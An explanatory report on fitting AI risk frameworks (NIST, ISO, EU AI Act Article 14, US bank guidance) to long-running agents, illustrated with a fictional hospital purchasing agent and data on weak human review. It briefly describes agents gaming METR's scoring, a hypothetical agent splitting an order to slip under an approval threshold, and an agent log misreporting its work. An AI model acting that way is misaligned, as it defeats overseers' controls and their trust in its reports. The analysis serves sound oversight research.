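# Adapting risk management frameworks to AI agents that act over long horizons

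## Risk management frameworks and long-running AI agents

A risk management framework is a structured set of roles, steps and controls that an organisation uses to find, judge, reduce and track risks. Banks, airlines and hospitals had such frameworks long before they had artificial intelligence (AI). In recent years standards bodies and governments have written versions for AI, mostly designed for software that produces a score or a paragraph of text, which a person reads before anything happens. These versions fit AI agents poorly. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking several actions with tools, with limited human direction, and some agents now run for hours or days. Adapting the frameworks means working out which parts still function when people review the system's actions only afterwards or not at all.

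There is some demand for this work. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked possible AI security projects for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026). They placed a risk management framework for agentic AI tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings reflect expert opinion, and one contributor co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

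### Hazard, likelihood, severity, control, residual risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over some period, and severity is how bad it would be. A control is anything an organisation puts in place to lower likelihood or severity, such as a rule, a software check or a second signature. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation applies its controls.

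Suppose a hospital pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month. Suppliers sometimes send the same invoice twice (the hazard), and clerks pay five of these duplicates in a typical month, losing €400 each time. The expected loss is 5 × €400 = €2,000 a month. The hospital then installs software that compares invoice numbers and catches four duplicates out of five. The hospital still pays one duplicate a month, so the residual risk is €400 a month. Another clerk might catch that one too, but the salary would be €3,000 a month, so the hospital would do better to accept the loss.

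Multiplying likelihood by severity is convenient, but it can give very different risks the same score. A one-in-a-hundred chance each month of losing €200,000 also comes to €2,000 a month, and few finance directors would treat the two risks alike. Some harms, such as an operation cancelled for want of sterile gloves, have no agreed price, which is why many organisations grade risks from low to high instead of in money. Likelihoods are also hard to estimate without records, and the hospital has years of records of its clerks' errors but none for a system it bought last week.

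### The NIST framework, the ISO standards and the law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions.

- **Govern.** The organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and decides how much risk it will tolerate. This function runs through the other three.
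- **Map.** Staff describe the system's setting: what it is for, who uses it, which parts come from outside suppliers, whom it could harm and how.
- **Measure.** They test the system and keep tracking it in use, with numbers where they can get them and structured judgement where they can't.
- **Manage.** They rank the risks, decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and prepare for incidents and recovery.

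In the invoice example, mapping finds the duplicate invoices, measuring produces the €2,000 figure, and managing includes choosing the software and deciding to accept the remaining €400. Governing determines who may make that decision. A team that puts a system to a new use has to map again, since NIST did not intend the four functions as a single pass from start to finish.

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) complement NIST's framework. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the standing policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on adapting a general risk management process to the particular risks of AI.

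All three are voluntary. An organisation can adopt only part of NIST's framework, or later drop it, and no regulator will fine it for that alone, although a customer may require the framework in a contract. The European Union's AI Act, however, is a law. Companies whose systems it classes as high-risk must meet its requirements, including human oversight, and authorities can penalise those that don't. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, which a voluntary standard can help them organise.

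None of these documents supplies a rule that a computer could apply to an agent in the middle of a task. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that the ISO and NIST documents set out aims, risk processes and lines of accountability, and that an organisation could satisfy them while its agent "still lacks meaningful runtime controls". Koch sees this as a reason to add a layer of translation between the standards and the software, since the standards are deliberately technology-neutral. The argument is based on public descriptions of the ISO standards, not a clause-by-clause reading, so it is more reliable about their general character than about any particular provision.

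### How an agent is built

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), by six cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Australia, the United States, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the parts of an agent. The central part is a large language model, a program trained on text, which interprets the situation and picks the next step. Tools let the agent carry out that step, for example by querying a database, sending an email or making a bank transfer. Memory holds notes and records that the agent can consult later. Planning workflows break a goal into steps and revise them as results come in. Some agents can also create other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of the job.

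These parts work in a loop. The model receives the goal and the current state and proposes an action. The surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next action, until the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit. The people who set up the agent choose its goals, the triggers that start it and its permissions.

A chatbot and an agent may run on the same model, but a chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody believes it or acts on it, while an agent's mistake may itself be an action, such as a payment. The agencies add that agents pursue objectives that people have only partly specified, and make long-term plans to reach them. Koch points out that an assessor can often judge a conventional generative model by its prompts and outputs, but an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of its plans, actions and changes of state during a task,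 can be unacceptable even if every step looks harmless.

In this fictional example, a public hospital gives an AI agent the job of keeping its wards supplied. The agent compares suppliers, places orders, pays invoices and keeps notes between sessions, so that on Thursday it can look up which supplier delivered late on Monday. It takes 2,000 actions in 30 days, or about one every 22 minutes, day and night. An action is a single use of a tool, such as looking up a price or paying a bill. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, and the company that built the agent is the developer.

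Koch works through a similar case, a company's purchasing agent that compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends out requests for approval. The hospital's agent also makes payments. Giving it that power is hard to reconcile with the advice of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners, who tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that, before handing a repetitive process to an agent, organisations ask whether it could be cut back or dropped.

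### Three meanings of "horizon"

People describe such agents as "long-horizon", and the phrase covers three different quantities:

1. the length of the task, counted in the working time a skilled person would need for it;
2. the time the agent runs unattended;
3. the delay before the consequences of an action appear.

Task length and running time are easy to confuse, but they can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the new model scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while running for less time: 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

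In the hospital example, task length, running time and the delay before an error is noticed are all very different. Comparing glove suppliers might take a purchasing clerk half an hour, so the task is short, but the agent runs for 30 days. If it orders the wrong size of glove on day 3, nobody may notice until a nurse opens the box in week six, after the run has ended. Each quantity matters to a different part of a risk management framework. Task length affects which jobs a hospital would consider delegating, running time affects how much happens between human checks, and the delay determines whether a check at the end of the month would find anything wrong.

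A month of short jobs also doesn't add up to a month-long task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. The hospital's 2,000 actions are only partly like that, because the orders draw on one budget and the agent relies on its own earlier notes, so an early error can affect later actions.

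### How METR measures task length

METR has done the most to turn task length into a number. Its researchers first give people with relevant expertise a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. For most tasks they take the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and check the runs for cases where the agent gamed the scoring. Finally they fit a logistic curve, which relates human time to the agent's chance of success. One way of writing it is

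P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs for the task, β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

Published time horizons have risen quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released that summer, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide suggests that the test had too few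 hard tasks left. METR (2026) had already noted that January, when it announced its enlarged task suite, that few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest models, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated 20 November. It added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The headline numbers have circulated mainly through the press. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one human work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly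 every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis treating the human task times as uncertain, because some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizon estimates were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate could become anything from about 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might also affect the doubling time.

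Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

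A hospital would have the more practical objection that a 50% chance of success is too low for paying bills. If β were 1, a value used here only to simplify the arithmetic, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a 10-hour horizon at 80% and one of about 24 minutes at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, though. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer that knew which jobs its agent always failed could assign those to people.

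Agents' results also depend on the kind of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and its human testers have about as much context as a new hire. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The November update is consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful.

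Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is enormous. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's measure, which gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, implying real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough because it sets a projection from a general capability index against company records of very different tasks. Naam also discusses the objections that the index may be a poor measure and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The factor of 133 could be well off, but METR's own findings on messy work would still lend some support to Naam's view.

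Hospital purchasers work with outdated catalogues, incomplete answers from suppliers, and preferences that may not be written down, such as a surgeon's preference for one brand of suture. A purchasing department deciding what to delegate to an agent would therefore learn more from running it on last year's orders, with payments disabled, than from any model's published time horizon.

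## What human-in-the-loop control means and where frameworks rely on it

Once the purchasing department has chosen which jobs to give its agent, it has to decide how closely a person will follow the work. A clerk could approve every order before it goes out, watch the orders as the agent places them, or read a summary at the end of the month. All three are called human oversight, but they stop different errors.

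### In, on and over the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves each consequential action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system at work and steps in when needed. A human over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews overall results. They also differ in what happens when the person is briefly away. With a human in the loop, consequential actions wait for approval. With a human on the loop, they go ahead unwatched. The absence makes no difference with a human over the loop, because that person doesn't follow individual actions.

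The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" in much the same way in its November 2026 framework for examiners. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a human on the loop must have "authority and practical ability to intervene". A clerk who can see payments on a screen but must phone the IT department to stop one doesn't meet that definition if payments clear in seconds.

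How many actions a human must approve depends on which ones count as "consequential". Looking up the price of gloves changes nothing, so nobody needs to approve it. If 300 of the agent's 2,000 actions place, change or pay for an order, a human in the loop has 300 decisions to make in 30 days, or ten a day. Some actions are harder to classify. If the agent writes in its notes that a supplier is unreliable, the note moves no money, but it may steer every later order away from that supplier. A hospital that requires approval for orders but not for notes leaves some of the judgements behind its purchases without human approval.

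Real arrangements often fall between the definitions, and how to classify them depends on how much of each action the person could have read before approving it. Suppose the agent proposes a plan on Monday for restocking the surgical wards, and the purchasing manager approves the plan as a whole rather than each step. If the plan lists items, quantities, suppliers and prices, and the software blocks any order that departs from it, the manager has approved the consequential actions in one batch and is in the loop. If the plan only says "restock the surgical wards for under €20,000", the manager has set a goal and a limit and is over the loop for every order that follows. Agents also revise their plans, so Monday's approval may cover little of what the agent does on Thursday.

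A clerk who clicks "approve" on every prompt is formally in the loop, since no order goes out without the click. But if the clerk would approve anything, the approval step catches no errors. The hospital can test this by adding a few absurd orders, such as 4,000 boxes of gloves instead of 40, and counting how many the clerk rejects. If the clerk rejects none, the hospital should estimate its residual risk as if the approval step did not exist.

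A clerk may also hear about a payment only after the agent orders it. If the hospital holds every payment for 24 hours and the clerk can cancel it in that time, the clerk is on the loop, because the payment goes through unless someone objects. If the money has already gone, the clerk is over the loop only if the reports lead someone to change the agent's goals or limits, and otherwise has information but no control.

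One agent can work under all of these arrangements at once. The hospital might require approval for payments above €5,000, have a clerk watch the smaller ones, and review price searches once a month. Describing each type of action as having a human in, on or over the loop would therefore be more accurate than applying one label to the whole agent.

### The argument that frameworks assume human control

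The case against using existing frameworks for agents has three premises.

1. Other controls leave some residual risk, and the framework relies on a person to catch it.
2. To catch a harmful action, the person has to see it before it takes effect, and understand it.
3. People can do this only when actions are few enough to read, separable enough to judge one at a time, and slow enough to wait for an answer.

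If all three are true, the frameworks work as intended only for systems whose actions are few, separable and slow. The hospital's agent works through the night, and its orders share one budget and one set of notes, so the frameworks would suit it poorly.

The premise about residual risk has its clearest support in Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as of 27 July 2026, paragraph 2 says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the Act's other requirements for these systems have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy,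 robustness and cybersecurity. The Act thus relies on a person to deal with risks that the other controls miss. The words "in particular" mean that oversight is not limited to residual risk, but that is plainly its main purpose.

US bank regulators took a softer line in their guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and recommends that people who use a model's output know its limitations and supplement it with other analysis. It also describes "effective challenge", in which independent experts with enough standing to force changes critically examine a model from its development onwards. Because these experts review the model rather than each output, their role is closer to being over the loop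 than in it.

The premise about seeing an action in advance is weaker. A clerk who notices a wrong glove order an hour after it was placed can still correct the error by cancelling the order before the lorry leaves. If late correction counts, the actions no longer have to be few or slow to start, but any harm has to develop slowly enough for somebody to notice and respond. The actions still have to be separable to some degree, given Koch's point that harmless-looking steps can add up to an unacceptable trajectory. Experiments can measure how well people keep up with an agent, but finding out whether a framework requires approval in advance means reading its text.

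### What Article 14 requires people to be able to do

Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the hospital's agent. The Act's high-risk list for stand-alone systems covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's account of the Act's recent amendments. The list doesn't cover buying gloves, though it could cover an agent that decided which patients qualified for a public service. Article 14 is still the most detailed legal description of human oversight discussed here, and applying it to the purchasing agent shows which parts suit agents.

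Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider (the Act's term for, roughly, the developer) must give the people who oversee a system. The table compares what these abilities would mean for software that recommends a supplier and for an agent that places orders and pays for them.

| Ability | Software that recommends a supplier | Agent that orders and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | The clerk learns which products it ranks badly | The clerk must also follow a changing series of orders, payments and notes |
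| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The clerk remembers not to accept the top suggestion too readily | The agent may offer no suggestion, so relying on it too much means not looking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The clerk reads the ranking and the reasons for it | The clerk works out from a log why the agent placed an order |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The clerk picks another supplier | The clerk cancels the order or recovers the payment, if that is still possible |
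| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The clerk closes the program | The clerk halts the agent without leaving orders half finished |

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how eleven legal and policy documents define agentic AI, raises an objection to the requirement to understand the system. It argues that an agent works out new paths to its goal as it goes, so the original developer cannot foresee its intermediate steps, while the Act depends on a fixed "intended purpose" and on reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paper is right that nobody can give the hospital a list of everything its agent will do, but its phrase "inherently unforeseeable" goes too far. If the agent has no tool for hiring staff and its bank account holds €50,000, the hospital knows quite a lot about what the agent can't do. The paper itself locates an agent's autonomy in its permissions, instructions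 and surrounding code, and an overseer can learn about all of these in advance.

Automation bias is harder to address by law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for it unevenly between providers and deployers, and that authorities would have trouble enforcing a duty to make people aware of it. They also argue that the focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The clerk who clicks through every prompt, for example, may know about automation bias and still have 60 prompts to clear before going home. The hospital, not the provider, decides how many prompts each clerk gets.

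To disregard or override a recommendation, the clerk only has to act differently from what the software suggested. An agent may already have acted, in which case the only option left is to reverse the action, and some actions cannot be reversed. The article's use of the word "reverse" suggests that the Act's drafters were not thinking only of prior approval. So does the stop button, which would be of little use on a system that waited for permission at every step.

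Paragraph 5 of Article 14 provides better evidence. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, and it forbids the deployer to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (EU or national law can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.) This is human-in-the-loop control. It shows that the drafters could require approval before action, and in Article 14 they did so for one kind of system.

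For all other high-risk systems, the article seems to require something close to a human on the loop. Paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", and paragraph 4 covers monitoring and interrupting them. A deployer that only read a monthly report would struggle to show that it met these requirements. It could argue that the provider has to supply the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that a monthly review takes place during the period of use because that period lasts years. I doubt that would persuade a regulator if the agent had been making irreversible decisions about people every few minutes.

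### When the duties apply

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. In 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

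The delay gives providers a year or more to adapt their oversight tools to agents. It also means that no authority has yet enforced the article, so arguments about what "effectively overseen" requires of an agent rest on the wording alone.

### Room for autonomy in the AI Act and NIST's framework

Defenders of the existing frameworks can point to paragraph 3 of Article 14, which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The law therefore allows for autonomous systems, and paragraph 3 does not prescribe a single form of oversight for them.

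This reply works against the claim that the Act requires a person to approve every step, but it doesn't show that the Act allows less oversight of more autonomous systems. "Commensurate with" normally means in proportion to, so more autonomy calls for more oversight, or at least stronger measures. The provider can build technical measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but the purpose of both is to let a person oversee the system. A €5,000 spending cap that silently blocks a payment is a useful control. It becomes part of human oversight when it also alerts a clerk, who can review the payment and decide what to do.

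NIST's framework is more permissive, and the argument that frameworks assume human control is wrong about it. Osmond and Jego quote the framework's statement that "human-AI configurations can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". An organisation could follow the framework while using an agent that nobody watches, provided it had mapped, measured and managed the risks of doing so.

However, the statement only describes the range of possible arrangements, and gives no method for choosing among them or for replacing what the person contributed once that person is gone. Osmond and Jego argue that the framework still doesn't suit agents, because it relies heavily on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which they say measure the accuracy of a fixed output against a known baseline. An agent produces a path that may differ each time. If testing misses some bad paths and nobody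 monitors the agent as it works, nothing catches them. This objection is serious for an organisation that tests only single answers, but less so for one that runs the agent through whole tasks and checks the results.

They also reject a sliding scale of autonomy. On their account, autonomy begins when developers put a model in a loop with tools, and this setup differs from a single answer in structure, not degree. This is a fair description of how engineers build agents, but it leaves out how much human approval an agent needs, which matters most to a deployer. Two copies of the purchasing agent can have identical code, but one may need approval for every payment while the other needs none. The two copies differ in autonomy, defined as how far an agent proceeds without human input, and they need different controls.

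### The April 2026 guidance for US banks

US regulators left AI agents out of their latest guidance on model risk, which drew attention because banks have managed the risks of statistical models for longer than most organisations have managed AI. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the guidance to replace a version dating from 2011, as the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms. A footnote in the new text describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and puts them outside its scope. The same sentences appear in the main text of *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change to banks. The blogger quintona also reported the exclusion in *Agent Risk Management*.

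The guidance would have suited agents poorly anyway. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can compare that estimate with what borrowers later do, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. An agent that handles disputed card charges might read emails, query a database, refund one customer and write to another, and much of that work produces no estimate to compare.

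The exclusion doesn't forbid banks from using such an agent or exempt the agent from supervision. According to the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that generative and agentic tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. Supervisory action also remains possible under the Federal Reserve's text if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

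The bank loses a template. Before April, according to quintona, an examiner asking about a generative AI system with a material impact would instinctively have turned to the 2011 guidance, although it was written for scorecards and valuation models. The bank now has to set its own standards, choose its own tests and thresholds, and explain why an informed outsider should find them reasonable. Its loss of legal protection is limited, because the new guidance isn't binding. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

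The exclusion can also leave only part of a process covered by the guidance. If the agent consults a conventional credit-scoring model before it offers a customer a loan, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The bank might validate the score thoroughly but have no comparable procedure for checking how the agent used it. A sensible bank would test the two together, since the guidance warns that even an accurate model can carry high risk when people misuse it.

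In the meantime, regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (June 2026), which cites Reuters. The agencies had also announced in April that they would ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

In November, the OCC alone issued a framework for examiners, OCC (2026), that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems the April guidance left out. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the official notice of that framework. "Super intelligence" is the term the OCC now uses, following an executive order, for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework's central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, however sophisticated the agent is. A simple rule-based program that can start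 transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may likewise adjust human involvement to the potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume of each use. A bank could therefore have one person approve large irreversible transfers in advance and another monitor small refunds. The framework creates no requirements, though, and most of it describes what banks "may" or "could" do. It was also prepared using AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the result, but this was human-in-the-loop control of a single document without time pressure.

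### Wording and practice

The claim that frameworks assume human control combines two assumptions, that someone can follow and interrupt a system and that someone approves its actions beforehand. Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly includes the ability to follow and interrupt, so an unwatched high-risk agent would be hard to reconcile with it. NIST's framework has no such condition. Prior approval is largely absent from both, except in Article 14's rule on biometric identification, and the OCC treats it as one option among others.

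Organisations seem to have added most of the approval steps themselves. quintona writes that companies built most of their AI governance programmes around bounded systems, such as a model that summarises a document or classifies a complaint, and chose controls to suit them, including prompt tests, output sampling and human sign-off. This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but it is consistent with the texts, which leave organisations free to choose other controls. For agents, quintona recommends human approval only at points where the agent's authority, the uncertainty and the possible consequences justify it.

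If a finance officer at the hospital has to approve every supplier payment, that rule may come from the hospital's own manual or from public spending laws, but not from Article 14 or NIST. Under those two texts, the hospital could replace the approvals with a 24-hour hold on payments. Somebody would then need to read the list of pending payments every day, including Sundays.

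## Whether people can oversee agents at the speed and volume at which they work

A hospital clerk who reviews a list of an AI agent's pending payments can stop a bad one only if the list contains the right information and the clerk understands it, has enough time, stays attentive to the end of the list, and has the authority to cancel a payment. Some of the information has to come from a source other than the agent, because an agent that misread a delivery note will probably repeat the mistake when it explains the payment.

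### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) groups most of these conditions under monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant signs available, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and an action that will still work when they take it.

An agent produces plenty of information, but the fact a reviewer needs may lie several steps before the action awaiting approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send the auditor that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The hospital's clerk could likewise let through a €4,800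 payment to a regular supplier without knowing that the agent had split a €9,600 order in two, which kept both halves under the €5,000 approval threshold.

People may also see the whole action without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Payments are easier to understand than computer commands, so the clerk has an advantage over a programmer here.

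The clerk can also check some facts independently. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. The clerk could catch a similar error by checking the hospital's bank statements and delivery notes. The agent's reasons for preferring one supplier are harder to verify, because they exist only in its own notes.

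Authority is the easiest condition to meet formally. The hospital can give the clerk a cancel button in an afternoon, but a clerk who is judged by the number of invoices cleared has a reason not to press it. Gaube and colleagues list such productivity targets among the incentives that undermine oversight.

### How many reviewers the hospital would need

If a person spends one minute on each action, the agent's 2,000 actions a month take about 33 hours to review, which is most of a working week. Fifty such agents would produce 100,000 actions a month and need 1,667 hours of review. At 160 working hours a month each, that would take about ten full-time reviewers.

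| What people review | Actions per agent | Hours per agent | Hours for 50 agents | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 33.3 | 1,667 | 10.4 |
| Actions that place, change or pay for an order | 300 | 5 | 250 | 1.6 |
| 5% of all actions | 100 | 1.7 | 83 | 0.5 |

Ten reviewers would be too few if every action had to wait for approval. The 50 agents together take an action every 26 seconds, day and night, so if each review takes one minute, the hospital needs at least three reviewers on duty at all times. Staffing one post around the clock takes 720 hours a month, or four and a half people, so three posts take about 14. With fewer staff, an order that an agent proposes at 2 a.m. waits until morning.

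Reviewing 5% of the agent's actions takes half of one person's time, and what the review catches depends on how the hospital chooses those actions. A random sample has a one-in-twenty chance of including a single harmful payment. If a fault affects 20 separate actions, such as a wrong price in the agent's notes, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Random review is therefore better at catching repeated errors than rare, expensive ones. The hospital could instead spend the same 100 minutes on the riskiest actions, which would cover a third of the 300 that affect an order and none of the other 1,700.

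The one-minute figure is an assumption, but experimental data suggest it is reasonable. When Hossain and colleagues asked people to approve or deny an agent's requests, the median decision took 16 seconds with a plain prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of earlier steps. At 39 seconds per decision, reviewing the agent's month would take about 21 hours. But these reviewers approved about a third of the unsafe requests, and the tasks they reviewed had at most 12 steps, not 2,000.

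### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Even 14 reviewers would protect the hospital only if they stayed alert and knew the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents makes people less alert and less familiar with the work. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow the situation, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in.

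Human oversight can weaken within hours. People develop approval fatigue when they answer so many prompts that, in the words of Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". (Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) Automation bias adds to the problem, and people are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view.

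Skills fade over months. A clerk who no longer compares suppliers forgets what gloves should cost, and then can't tell when the agent has overpaid. A newly hired clerk may never learn what they should cost.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may make such summaries more common, which gives users even less reason to look closely. The paper presents this as a risk, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

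Much of the support for the argument comes from research on older automation or on AI that isn't an agent. Bainbridge's paper was an analysis, not an experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Endsley and Kiris (1995) on operators who lose track of a situation once a machine runs it, and Cummings and colleagues (2013) on boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. For skill loss, they cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied endoscopists at several centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopies. That study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the result. Mitchell and colleagues give no effect sizes for these works. The works make the concern plausible, but a hospital couldn't use them to estimate how quickly its clerks' performance would decline.

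*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. The interviews show that some developers take such shortcuts, but they don't measure how many errors get through as a result. Passi is an author of both papers.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but only a study that follows the same overseers for months could show whether they improve or decline.

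### Experiments with people who oversee agents

In the largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the company's agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later group may also have included more testers who clicked quickly from the start, since they would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

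Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files. But they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real reviewers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

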